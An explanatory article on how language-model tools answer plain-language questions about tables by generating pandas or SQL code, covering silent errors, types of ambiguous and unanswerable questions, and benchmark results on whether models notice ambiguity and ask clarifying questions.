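# How reliable are language models at answering plain-language questions about tables? Ambiguous questions, complex requests and unsupported answers

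## What happens when a language model answers a question about a table?

Table question answering means answering a question in ordinary language using data in rows and columns, such as a spreadsheet, a CSV file (plain text with commas between the values) or a database. Many current tools use code generation, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) writes a short program and the tool runs it on the data. The user gets back a number, a table, a chart or a sentence. This method suits tables too large to paste into a prompt, and it leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software.

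Researchers first worked on text-to-SQL, which translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. More recent work translates them into code for pandas, a library for the programming language Python that analysts use on data from files. In both cases, a program can run without errors and still compute something other than what the user wanted. The user may not be able to tell. For example, the makers of PandasAI, an open-source Python library for asking questions about tables, recommend it particularly to people who do not know SQL or Python.

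### From the question to the answer

A small table of orders will serve as the example. All dates fall in 2026.

| order_id | customer | region | order_date | ship_date | list_price | paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ames | North | 5 Jan | 9 Jan | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | Ames | North | 28 Jan | 2 Feb | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | Boro | South | 3 Feb | 4 Feb | 400 | 300 |
| 4 | Cole | South | 10 Feb | 15 Feb | 150 | 150 |
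| 5 | Cole | North | 20 Feb | 1 Mar | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | Dunn | South | 25 Feb | (blank) | 500 | 0 |

Programmers call this table a dataframe once a Python program has loaded it into memory. Its schema gives the column names, the type of each column (text, number, date) and, where there are several tables, the links between them, but not the data itself.

Suppose the user asks, "For orders with an order_date in February 2026, what is the total of paid in each region?" Few people talk like this, but the model doesn't have to guess what the user means.

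The model usually receives a sample or description of the table rather than the whole table. According to PandasAI's documentation page *NL Layer*, the prompt contains the question, the table headers and 5 to 10 rows. For datasight, *What the AI sees* lists column names and types, row counts, a plain-English description of the data and some example queries. *I2R NLP at SemEval 2025 Task 8*, a dataframe system from a 2025 research competition, first had a model predict the type of answer the question called for, then added that prediction to the prompt. Without this prediction, accuracy on the development questions fell from 87% to about 82%.

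These choices can leave out information the model needs. An early version of PandasAI showed the model the output of `df.head()`, a pandas command that returns the first five rows of a table by default. In the orders table, the only blank ship date is in order 6, just after those five rows, so the model would write its program with no sign that blanks exist.

For the February question a correct pandas program takes two lines:

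```python
feb = df[(df["order_date"] >= "2026-02-01") & (df["order_date"] < "2026-03-01")]
result = feb.groupby("region")["paid"].sum()
```

The first line keeps orders 3, 4, 5 and 6. The second sorts them into regions and adds up `paid` within each: 50 for North (order 5 alone), and 300 + 150 + 0 = 450 for South. The same request in SQL reads:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(paid)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-02-01' AND order_date < '2026-03-01'
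GROUP BY region;
```

SQL is declarative, which means the query describes the result and the database engine works out the steps, whereas a pandas program spells out the steps in order.

Both programs work correctly only if `order_date` holds real dates. A CSV file holds only text, and unless someone converts the column, pandas will compare "3 Feb" with "2026-02-01" character by character. With the dates written as in the table above, no row passes both conditions, so the program runs but returns an empty result.

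The tool then runs the code, which is a security risk because no person has read it. LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine* page, which describes another tool of this type, warns against using that tool in production without heavy sandboxing, which means running the code in an isolated environment where harmful code can do little damage. PandasAI's *Agent* page offers an optional sandbox.

The program may crash, for example because the model wrote `df["amount"]` and no column has that name. Tools commonly send the failed code and Python's error message back to the model and ask it to try again. PandasAI allows three retries by default.

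The last step is the reply. PandasAI's *Chat* feature automatically chooses between a dataframe, a chart, text, a number and a structured error, and the user can view the generated code. If the reply is a sentence, a model may write that too. For example, datasight sends a model a few rows of the result to write from. The meaning can change again at this step. "Customers in the South paid 450 in February" is a plausible but inaccurate summary of the result above, because the table records when customers ordered, not when they paid.

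The sequence has no step for checking with the user what the question meant. In version 2 of PandasAI, a programmer could call one function that returned up to three clarification questions and another that explained an answer, according to that version's *Getting started* guide. PandasAI's *Backwards Compatibility* page lists both functions as removed in version 3.

### Crashes and silent errors

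A crash is a harmless failure, because either the retry loop repairs it or the user sees that something went wrong. A silent error is a wrong answer from a program that ran without an error message. The retry loop cannot catch it, because the loop starts only after a crash.

Retries can even turn a crash into a silent error. Suppose the user asks which region made the most profit. The model writes `df["profit"]`, Python reports that the column does not exist, and the model uses `paid` on its second attempt. The program now runs and returns 340 for North and 450 for South, and the user reads that the South was more profitable. The table contains no costs, so it can't support that answer, but the user never sees the error message showing that the profit column was missing.

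PandasAI's documentation contains two examples that give wrong answers. The first example on the *Agent* page has sales figures for ten countries and a request for the top five. The output shown is China, the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia, but fifth place should go to the United Kingdom, which has sales of 3,200 to Australia's 2,600. A person may have typed that output by hand, but it still looks plausible. Further down, a sample program calculates sales for the current fiscal year by taking today's date, replacing the day and month with 1 April, and adding up all sales from then on. This works from April to December, but from January to March the starting date is in the future, so the program reports sales of zero.

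### One correct program, several, or none

Some silent errors are coding mistakes, like the one in the fiscal-year program. Others begin with the question, and to understand these it helps to count the programs that would answer it correctly.

The February question above has one correct result, however one writes the code. A question is ambiguous if two or more programs could correctly answer it from the given data but give different results. "How many orders were there in February?" is ambiguous on the orders table because the count is four by `order_date` and three by `ship_date`, and the wording doesn't make clear which date the user meant. A question is unanswerable, like the one about profit, if no program can correctly answer it from the given data.

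Under these definitions, a question is ambiguous only if its readings give different results on the given data. In PandasAI's country example, the user goes on to ask which country has the most deals. The table has one column for deals opened and another for deals closed, so the question has two readings. The United States leads in both columns, with 142 and 120, so the programs for both readings return the same country. The question would be ambiguous only if the numbers changed so that a different country led each column. A tool therefore cannot always recognise ambiguity from the wording and the column names, and sometimes has to run both programs.

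Most experiments in this field assume a single correct reading and measure execution accuracy. For each of *N* questions, the benchmark (a standard set of test questions) supplies the data *D* and a reference program *P*, which its makers treat as the correct reading. The model writes its own program *P′*. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which both programs return the same result:

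$$
\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{execute}(P'_i, D_i) = \mathrm{execute}(P_i, D_i)\,\big]
$$

The bold 1 equals one if the two results match and zero if they do not. The measure sensibly ignores how the code looks, since two quite different programs can be equally right. It also marks a model wrong for choosing a defensible reading of the question that the benchmark's makers did not choose. Pandas may return a small table where SQL returns a single number, and each benchmark has its own rules for treating two such results as equal.

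### An early catalogue of errors

*DataFrame QA* (Ye, Du and Wang, 2024) tested a strict form of the pipeline in which the model received only column names and data types, and no rows, to protect private data. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, correctly answered 85.5% of questions at the first attempt on WikiSQL, an established set of mostly simple lookups, and 97.2% on a new set of 547 analytical questions about 11 dataframes.

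The second figure makes the method look better than it is, because the test left out most of the hard cases. GPT-4 had itself written the questions and the reference programs, and the researchers then removed faulty pairs and any question that the column headers alone could not settle. On WikiSQL, which had not been filtered this way, Ye and colleagues found problems unrelated to the model's coding ability in 11.6% of the questions: 5% did not match their reference answers, another 5% were ambiguous, and the rest had stray quotation marks.

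Their catalogue of typical failures has eight entries, and it is instructive to sort them by whether the program would crash. One question asked for the most common age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. The model wrote `df['Age'].mode()`, but the table had no Age column, only a count of growth rings, from which biologists estimate age. That program crashes. Most of the other examples would run:

- Asked which province the electorate "grey and bell" is in, the model searched for two electorates, "grey" and "bell".
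- Asked about the severity of heart disease, it grouped the patients by a column named `ca` when the severity was in `num`.
- Asked for "the total amount" of a category, it added up the values, where the reference program counted the rows.

Sample rows might have prevented the first error by showing the model the full name. They would have done little to prevent the third, which came from the word "total". The researchers usually responded by adding to the prompt, for example with column descriptions or quotation marks around names, but this assumes that the user already knows where the model will go wrong.

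More instructions did not always help either. Ye and colleagues converted all text in the WikiSQL tables to lower case and stated this in the instructions. CodeLlama, a family of coding models from Meta, still capitalised proper names, searching for "Terrence Ross" in a table that contained "terrence ross". The 13-billion-parameter version made this error 2,368 times, compared with 175 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Ye and colleagues attributed this to patterns from the training data overriding the instruction.

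### Do results from databases hold for dataframes?

Much of the evidence on ambiguous and unanswerable questions comes from text-to-SQL, so a user of a dataframe tool needs to know how well it applies there. Two studies from 2026 tested models on the same questions in both SQL and dataframe code.

Both start from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark that Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* BIRD has more than 12,000 pairs of questions and queries on 95 databases, according to *Agent Bain vs. Agent McKinsey* (2025), a later benchmark for business questions. In *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) built BIRD-Python from BIRD's development questions. They exported the databases to CSV files, paired each reference query with a reference program in pandas, and corrected faulty references. One reference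 query, for a question about schools in Alameda county, had searched for schools in Lake county instead.

Repairing the questions was enough to close the gap between SQL and pandas for Qwen3-Max, the largest model in the test. It scored 60.4% in SQL and 55.3% in pandas on the original questions, and 63.1% and 63.4% on the repaired ones. Smaller models still did worse in pandas after the repairs. Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, for example, scored 52.9% in SQL and 36.0% in pandas.

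Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between pandas and SQL more to missing information than to weak coding. A pandas program has to spell out decisions that a database engine makes by default, and a model can't tell from a vague question how to make them. To test this explanation, they let each model ask one clarifying question before writing code. A second model, which could see the reference program, answered in plain language. Accuracy rose for every model in both pandas and SQL. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 went from 60.1% to 72.5% in pandas and from 61.8% to 72.8% in SQL. But the clarifications opened a new gap for Qwen3-Max, which scored 73.2% in pandas and 80.1% in SQL. The paper's claim that pandas and SQL reach parity therefore holds for the two smaller models in the experiment but not for the largest. Because the second model had the reference program, it was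 also better informed than most users would be.

The later and larger study, *BIRD-Persona* (Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026), rewrote each BIRD-Python question in two styles, a business style that avoids column names and a technical style that spells out tables, columns, filters and output format. It tested nine models, all at least a generation behind the best available when the paper appeared in November 2026. Eight of the nine did better with SQL, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

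The wording of the question made a much bigger difference than the language of the program. Averaged over the models, technical wording gave 88.9% in SQL and 76.6% in pandas, while business wording gave 56.1% and 49.4%. Hill and colleagues point out that style only partly explains this gap, because the technical versions also contain more information, at about 58 words compared with 14. People without technical training leave out that sort of information.

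Hill and colleagues also report how often the programs crashed. Subtracting the crashes from all wrong answers leaves the silent errors, which the table below shows for each model as a percentage of all answers.

| Model | pandas: correct | pandas: crashed | pandas: silent error | SQL: correct | SQL: crashed | SQL: silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 3.6 | 25.0 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 23.2 |
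| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 7.0 | 25.6 | 74.1 | 1.7 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.6 | 9.8 | 23.6 | 62.3 | 16.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.4 | 4.0 | 32.6 | 72.1 | 1.9 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61.2 | 2.2 | 36.6 | 71.4 | 1.9 | 26.7 |
| GLM-4 32B | 58.7 | 12.9 | 28.4 | 62.1 | 10.5 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.4 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 69.0 | 5.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 50.0 | 19.7 | 30.3 | 69.0 | 4.2 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 47.7 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 68.8 | 5.4 | 25.8 |

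In SQL, the crash rate varies more than fiftyfold between models, while the rate of silent errors stays between 21% and 27%. The better models in this group wrote code that ran, but they were not much better at matching the reference program's result. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in SQL, 99% of wrong answers came without an error message. Some of these silent errors will be reasonable readings of the question that the benchmark did not choose, so the figures are an upper estimate of how many answers would mislead someone. A retry loop would also turn some crashes into answers, some of them wrong.

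Part of the gap between the languages comes from defaults that few users know about. For the request "total list_price for each ship_date" on the orders table, SQL returns six groups, including one for the blank date with a total of 500. In pandas the obvious program, `df.groupby("ship_date")["list_price"].sum()`, returns five. According to the pandas documentation, the library drops any row whose grouping value is missing unless the programmer sets `dropna=False`. The result leaves out order 6, which accounts for 500 of the 1,400 in the table. Hu and colleagues found a model making this mistake with schools whose funding type was blank. They also found that the two languages can break ties differently, so a "top five" with equal values at the cut-off may name different cities depending on the language used.

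A text-to-SQL result is therefore fair evidence of how models read a question, since they do that before the choice of language matters much. It is weaker evidence of how often a dataframe tool will be wrong, and probably underestimates the errors, especially for smaller models and for requests that call for many columns. Hill and colleagues found that pandas fell further behind SQL on such requests for eight of the nine models. Even the pandas scores come from favourable conditions, because Hu and colleagues gave the models clean data and a full database schema along with the files. A typical spreadsheet has no written schema, and its dates may well be stored as text.

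## What makes a question about a table ambiguous?

"How many orders were there in February?" is ambiguous on the orders table because "in February" could refer to either of two date columns. A question can also be ambiguous because a name matches two people, the sentence has two possible grammatical structures, or the meaning of "my" depends on who is asking.

### Seven types of ambiguity

The table below follows the taxonomy that Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues drew up in *ABISS* (2026) for testing text-to-SQL systems. The examples refer to an imaginary university database with tables of students, professors and courses.

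| Type | Question | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns fit one word | "List the students' email addresses." | The personal address or the university address |
| Two entities fit one name | "What grade did Smith get?" | Any of the students named Smith |
| Vague term | "Who are the recent hires?" | People hired in the past month, year or five years |
| Scope of "each" or "every" | "Which courses does every student take?" | The courses that all students share, or a separate list for each student |
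| Attachment | "List the professors and students in engineering." | All professors, or only those in engineering |
| Missing fact about the user | "What are my courses?" | One list for each person who might be asking |
| Conflicting definitions | "Which students perform best?" | By average grade or by credits earned, if the tool's background notes define performance both ways |

For most of these types, a tool could list every reading and let the user choose. It cannot do so for "recent", because any date could be the cut-off. In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed a database interface that lets users pick from a list when the number of readings is finite and set a slider when the question leaves a number open.

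Ambiguous and unanswerable questions are sometimes hard to tell apart. Sullutrone and colleagues classify "my courses" as ambiguous because there is one valid query for each possible user. But they classify a request for letter grades as unanswerable if nothing explains how to convert the numbers. One could equally call that request ambiguous, because there is one valid query for each possible conversion, and a user who knows the conversion could supply it as easily as a name.

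Whether a question is ambiguous also depends on the data. Hu and colleagues point out in ARCS that "New York" can mean a city or a state, but has only one reading in a database with only a city column. Conversely, a precise phrase becomes ambiguous if several address columns record the city.

The PandasAI question about the country with the most deals had two readings, but both gave the same answer, the United States. The formal definition in ABISS would still count the question as ambiguous, because the programs for the two readings could return different answers if the table held other numbers. However, the researchers excluded questions from their test set if both readings returned the same result. The broader, formal definition makes sense for a question that someone saves and runs every month, since new rows can make the two programs return different answers.

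### Two questions about the orders table

"Who is our top customer?" leaves out what "top" measures. The orders table supports at least three measures:

| Customer | Number of orders | Total paid | Total list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 2 | 290 | 300 |
| Boro | 1 | 300 | 400 |
| Cole | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Dunn | 1 | 0 | 500 |

Ames and Cole tie for top customer by number of orders. Boro is first by amount paid, 10 ahead of Ames. Dunn is first by list price, with the largest order in the table, but has paid nothing for it.

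The tie is a separate problem. A typical pandas program to find the customer with the most orders would be `df.groupby("customer")["order_id"].count().idxmax()`, which returns only Ames. The grouping step sorts the customers alphabetically, and `idxmax()` returns the first one with the highest count, so the program omits Cole without an error message.

Researchers disagree about whether a tie makes a question ambiguous. In *The Problem of Ambiguity in Table Question Answering*, Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues (2026) count ties as one of six types of ambiguity. Another type is a missing unit, such as a salary column that could be monthly or annual. In ARCS, Hu and colleagues treat ties as a matter of convention, like rounding, that a tool should handle with one rule for all questions.

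*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a paper about general-knowledge questions, takes a third position, defining a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict. The answers "Ames" and "Cole" do not conflict, since both customers placed two orders, but "Boro" and "Dunn" do, because each is the top customer only under a different meaning of "top". A table tool that makes this distinction can handle a tie by naming both customers, without asking the user anything.

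"What were February sales?" leaves two things open, the date that puts a sale in February and the amount to add up:

| | Paid | List price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered in February | 500 | 1,100 |
| Shipped in February | 650 | 750 |

The largest total is more than twice the smallest. ARCS gives a similar example, in which total sales revenue depends on how one treats refunded, cancelled and partly returned orders. Order 6 raises the same kind of problem, because the customer has not paid for it and the company has not shipped it. Deciding whether it counts as a sale doubles the number of possible programs to eight but adds only one new total, 600, because the order contributes nothing to the other three.

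ARCS has 413 different queries for 101 questions, an average of about four readings per question. Its makers chose the questions for their ambiguity, so ordinary questions will usually have fewer readings. Writing out all the readings and queries took one annotator about two and a half hours per question.

### Early tests of ambiguity

Two benchmarks from 2024 show how researchers first measured particular types of ambiguity. Both used SQL.

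In *Evaluating Ambiguous Questions in Semantic Parsing*, Papicchio, Papotti and Cagliero studied questions in which one word fits several columns. One of their tables records the length, diameter and height of abalone, so "size" could mean any of the three. Their method, DAMBER, starts from an existing collection of 13 tables in which ten people had looked for pairs of columns that one word could describe. The ten people had found such a word for 252 of 1,321 pairs, or 19%. DAMBER generates clear questions with matching SQL and then replaces the column name with the ambiguous word, for example changing "length" to "distance".

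Older models built specially for tables often searched for a column called "distance", which does not exist, so their queries crashed and the failure was visible. GPT-3.5 usually picked a real column, but without saying that it had made a choice. Its average scores ranged from 0.60 on the abalone table to 0.98 on the easiest one, where 1 is perfect. The scoring accepted any matching column, so a model could score well without noticing that there were others.

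When the question asked only for a list, GPT-3.5 often returned all the candidate columns. Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti accept this as a valid answer in *Evaluating Ambiguous Questions in Text2SQL*, a shorter version of the paper. They call the problem "column ambiguity" and say it accounts for most ambiguous cases in practice.

The same group later tested models on company data in *SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025). They scored each model on how many readings of a question it found and how many of its queries were right. On simple requests to list a column, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.95 when the wording was clear and 0.06 when it was ambiguous.

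The other 2024 benchmark, AMBROSIA, covers ambiguity in the language of the question. Saparina and Lapata included scope, attachment and a type they call vagueness. Their example of vagueness is "Who issued CD Special?", where the issuer of this savings product could be a bank, one of its branches or both. They don't use the term for an open cut-off like "recent".

Few existing databases could support such ambiguous questions. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean the activities that all gyms have in common, but that reading returns nothing if there are none. Saparina and Lapata therefore used a language model to generate 846 small databases with the necessary structure. Human annotators wrote 1,277 ambiguous questions about them, and the researchers ran the query for every reading to check that each returned a different, non-empty result.

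The models then received the whole database, a warning that the question might be ambiguous, and an instruction to write one query per reading. The best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, produced 31% of the expected queries for ambiguous questions. It produced 65% when annotators rewrote each reading as a clear question. A model that always wrote a query for only one reading would have about the same drop, because it could produce at most half of the expected queries for a question with two readings. Llama found every reading for only 2% of the ambiguous questions.

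The model also strongly favored one reading. Of its correct queries for attachment questions, 98% applied the description to both groups. If asked for "the professors and students in engineering", such a model would nearly always leave out professors in other departments. A user who wanted all the professors would get an incomplete list, with no sign that anyone was missing.

These models are old, but ambiguity still causes trouble for much newer ones. On ARCS, gpt-6-sol had an execution accuracy of 51%, even though it could ask a simulated user questions before answering.

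### Is ambiguity a defect?

Most of this research treats ambiguity as a defect that a tool should detect and remove. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a dataset of incomplete questions about tables, has labels for unclear intent, for missing details such as the city, and for references to something that is not in the database. It lists a missing city under "error type". The labels indicate when the system should ask for clarification.

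In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) use the term "ungrounded success" for cases where a tool picks one reading of a question without saying so and happens to give the answer the user wanted. They object to this because the same behaviour would fail if the user had meant something slightly different.

However, removing every ambiguity can take more questions than most people would tolerate. Li and colleagues raised accuracy on one set of database questions from 65% to 89% by telling a model to ask ten clarifying questions instead of two. With ten, about half of the model's questions were either unimportant or impossible for the simulated user to answer.

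Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are we asking the right questions?*, treat ambiguity as part of a division of labour rather than a defect. In their view, the user specifies some things and deliberately leaves others to the system. They call a question cooperative if the system can reasonably infer a usable reading, and uncooperative if it lacks the information for any valid reading.

The system can make that inference in two ways. In conventional grounding, it fills a gap with common knowledge, so that "highest mountain" means the highest in the world. In selective grounding, it chooses among several reasonable options the user left open. For example, a request for the "relationship between" two columns could mean Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, or Spearman's, which compares their rankings. In this framework, a question is unambiguous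 if it needs only conventional grounding, and ambiguous but still cooperative if it needs selective grounding.

Gomm and colleagues used this framework to examine 15 benchmarks, including BIRD. They took up to 500 questions from each and had GPT-5 judge them on five points: the things the question is about, the period, the place or organisation, the purpose, and the method of calculation. A question counted as unambiguous only if its wording or a safe default, such as using the latest figures, made each of the five clear. An expert reviewed the labels for 148 questions and agreed with the overall verdict on 95% of them. This figure may overstate the labels' accuracy, because the expert was correcting GPT-5's labels and not classifying the questions independently.

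Only a small fraction of the questions across the benchmarks were unambiguous. The share was particularly low in DA-Eval and DA-Code, which test complex data analysis. Yet most of the benchmarks accept only one answer. Gomm and colleagues conclude that the scores mix the ability to carry out a clear request with the ability to choose a sensible reading of an open one. They propose testing the first ability with unambiguous questions and the second with cooperative questions that have several acceptable answers.

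Gomm and colleagues' count probably overstates the problem for someone who has uploaded a spreadsheet. For three of the five points, GPT-5 had to imagine a researcher who could access every table in the world but could not ask anything. "The company's revenue" is ambiguous by that standard because it does not name the company, but it is clear to a user who has the company's accounts open. Gomm and colleagues note that people using text-to-SQL know which database they are querying. They also report that many questions had a clear method of calculation and failed only because they did not specify which data to use.

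"Who is our top customer?" would be ambiguous even with the right table. For the points about purpose and method, GPT-5's instructions were to assume that an analyst already had the perfect dataset. They included "how should I calculate 'top'?" as an example of what the analyst might still need to ask.

### February sales under both views

If ambiguity is a defect, a tool that receives "What were February sales?" should ask which date and which amount the user means. The ARCS interface would present these as two separate choices, which is easier than comparing four complete versions of the question. If a question had five such gaps with two options each, the user would make five choices instead of comparing 32 versions.

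On the cooperative view, the tool can fill some gaps itself. The user did not give a year, but the tool can infer it because all the orders are from 2026. It is harder to argue that the user left the choice of date and amount open on purpose. Someone who asks about the relationship between two columns may well accept either measure of correlation, but someone who asks for February sales probably expects one particular figure and may not know that the table has two dates. The wording is the same whether the user delegated the choice or overlooked it, so a tool cannot tell from the question alone whether it may choose.

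Asking every time is not ideal either. If a company always reports sales as the amount paid, by order date, its staff would soon tire of answering the same two questions each month. A written definition that the tool can read would let it answer 500 without asking.

Where no definition exists, both views allow an answer that shows its assumptions. Gomm and colleagues want systems to disclose their choices so that users can correct them, and to consult the user when they cannot resolve a question. ARCS gives full marks to a query that returns all the readings in one table, and counts no user effort. *PRACTIQ*, a dataset of conversations about databases, includes some replies that cover several readings instead of asking for clarification. For February sales, the small table of four totals would be enough. Showing every reading does not work when there are 32 of them, or when a word like "recent"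 has no fixed list of readings.

The practical disagreement is then about which missing details justify interrupting the user. The instructions Gomm and colleagues gave GPT-5 suggest a workable rule, which is to worry about a missing detail only if it could materially change the request or the result. A tool can check the effect on the result by running a program for each reading. If the results agree, as they did for the country with the most deals, it can answer. If they range from 500 to 1,100, it should show the alternatives or ask. But this check works only if the model thinks of the second reading, and the models Sullutrone and colleagues tested mistook about half of the ambiguous questions for clear ones.

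## Do models notice ambiguity, and does asking the user fix it?

Asking the user works well when the model asks about the detail that changes the result. Often the model does not ask at all, because it has not detected that the question has a second reading. In other cases it asks about several other details instead.

To measure this, researchers need someone to answer the model's questions. Some datasets use conversations written in advance. *PRACTIQ*, for example, has about 2,800 four-turn conversations written by a language model. As Sullutrone and colleagues point out, such a test shows whether a model can use a clarification, but not whether it would have asked for one. Their benchmark, ABISS, therefore simulates the user with language models that are given the user's intended meaning.

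### How ABISS works

The questions cover 22 databases, half from BIRD and half from Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark. Three large open models (GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron) wrote the questions to specified types of ambiguity, styles and difficulty levels. For each ambiguous question, the model also supplied two readings, each with a reference query and a hidden note on what the user meant. For "List recent courses", "recent" might mean the past month in one note and the past year in the other.

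Ten automatic checks then removed nearly two-thirds of the candidates. The two checks that matter most for ambiguity required that the two reference queries return different results and that another model reach the right result for each reading after seeing the hidden note. When models voted on a question, the vote of the model that wrote it did not count. In the end, 5,855 questions remained, with each reading of an ambiguous question counted separately.

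Two experts found some remaining errors in a sample of 130 questions. They considered both readings natural for 84% of the ambiguous questions. They judged 93% of the reference queries correct in the Spider half but only 74% in the BIRD half, so the BIRD scores are less reliable.

In each test conversation, the model being tested can write a query, explain why the data cannot answer the question, or ask up to three clarifying questions. The three models that wrote the benchmark vote on whether a clarifying question addresses the real ambiguity. If it does, one of the three replies using the hidden note. If it concerns a side issue, such as the sort order, the reply uses the relevant part of the reference query. Any other question gets a fixed refusal. In an audit of 220 replies, people agreed with about 95% of the votes and found no leaked SQL. Most of the mistakes were refusals to answer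 reasonable questions.

Each ambiguous question appears in two conversations, one for each reading. A model that always gives the same answer can therefore satisfy only one of the two users, unless that answer includes both results.

### How much asking helps

Sullutrone and colleagues tested nine open models and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model. The table shows the models' average execution accuracy on ambiguous questions.

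| Condition | ABISS-BIRD | ABISS-Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Must respond at once, without asking | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| May ask, using its own classification of the question | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| May ask, knowing the correct type of ambiguity | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| Receives the user's meaning in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |

The first row makes answering without asking look worse than it is, because the models often declined to answer. They were told that the question was ambiguous but could not ask about it. The four largest open models declined about 60% of the ambiguous questions, and the five smaller ones about 30%. A tool that always answers would score higher, because its guess would be right for one of the two users.

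The comparison between the last two rows is sounder. Once a model had a relevant reply from the user, it was only 2 to 3 points less accurate than when it was given the meaning in advance. Most of the rest of the gap between the rows came from conversations in which the model never asked. Qwen3.8-Flash was less accurate than GPT-OSS and Nemotron when all three knew the user's meaning, but it overtook both in conversation because it asked the user about 96% of the ambiguous questions.

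Even when the intended meaning was given in advance, more than a quarter of the answers on ABISS-BIRD were wrong. Clarifying a question cannot fix a badly written query or a faulty reference query.

### Why models don't ask

Before the conversations, each model had to classify every question as answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable. The models correctly classified 98% to 99% of the answerable questions, but labelled about half of the ambiguous ones answerable. The four largest open models correctly classified just under 60% of the ambiguous questions, and the five smaller ones about 40%.

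When the models correctly flagged a question as ambiguous, they named the right type of ambiguity about 95% of the time. They usually detected vague words like "recent" and references to the user, as in "my courses". But they detected no more than a quarter of the questions made ambiguous by their sentence structure, such as "List the professors and students in engineering".

A wrong classification also made the models less likely to ask the user. When they had called an ambiguous question answerable, they asked in only 15% of conversations, compared with 80% when Sullutrone and colleagues gave them the correct type for the same questions. Among the two best classifiers, the rate rose from 0.8% to 89.5% for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 3.0% to 59.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The smaller models asked in about 46% of these conversations with no classification at all, but in only 18% after their own wrong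 one. A tool that classifies questions first and asks only about those it labels ambiguous can therefore ask less often than one that doesn't classify them.

When models answered ambiguous questions without asking the user for clarification, they tended to choose the same reading. Sullutrone and colleagues looked at 259 ambiguous questions on which at least five models favoured one reading over the other. On average, 94% of those models favoured the same reading, compared with the 64% expected from random choices. The models also asked for clarification less often when this shared preference was strong. Agreement between several models is therefore poor evidence that a question is clear.

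Still, people may often mean the shared default. ABISS has exactly one user for each reading, so the less common reading is right in half of the conversations. Nobody has measured how often real users mean that reading when they ask these questions. If nine people in ten mean the default, a model that follows it without asking will do much better in practice than in ABISS.

### Asking about the wrong details

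An ABISS question has one main ambiguity, so a single good clarifying question usually settles it. Ordinary requests can leave several things open at once. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, studied this problem in pandas code, using the BIRD-Python questions under the name BIRD-Pandas. Their experiment has three phases:

1. The model lists the decisions that the request leaves open and turns each one into a clarifying question. It writes no code yet.
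2. The model gets its answers. A program looks up facts about the data in the CSV files. Qwen3-Max, which can see the reference program, answers questions about rules and methods in plain language.
3. The model writes its program from the original request and the answers.

In the first phase, the prompt tells the model to consider five kinds of decision. Each of them could arise with the orders table:

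| Kind of decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Which data to use | Does "in February" refer to `order_date` or `ship_date`? |
| Which business rule applies | Does an order that nobody has paid for count as a sale? |
| How to calculate | Does "number of customers" mean rows or different names? |
| What to return | If two customers tie for first place, should both appear? |
| What to do in special cases | What happens to an order with a blank ship date? |

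All twelve models became more accurate, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Without asking | With answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 81.7% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.9% | 77.8% | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.1% | 75.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 62.8% | 73.7% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.9% | 66.4% | 28.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.4% | 65.5% | 6.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4% | 52.5% | 6.2 |
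| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.1% | 41.6% | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.6% | 36.7% | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 18.3% | 26.1% | 7.8 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 13.2% | 16.2% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 6.3 |

These are net gains. Qwen3-Max, for example, corrected 265 of its earlier errors but got 98 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

For four of the models, Hu and colleagues traced each remaining failure to the first phase where the decisive detail was lost. The most common cause was a decision the model had never asked about, which accounted for 38.6% of the failures for Qwen3-Max, 62.4% for Qwen3.6-27B, 67.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest came from inadequate answers, answers the model ignored, and coding mistakes.

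In the failed cases, 84% of the models' questions concerned a decision that the reference program depended on. But the questions covered only 75% of such decisions, and missing one is enough to make a result wrong. Gemini typically asked one or two questions per request, while the other three models more often asked at least three.

One request was for the school in Contra Costa county with the most test takers. Qwen3.6-27B asked which columns held the county and the school's name, and how to handle ties and missing counts. It received and followed an answer to each question. But it did not ask whether to exclude the table's summary rows, which had no school name, and its program returned a blank instead of Dougherty Valley High.

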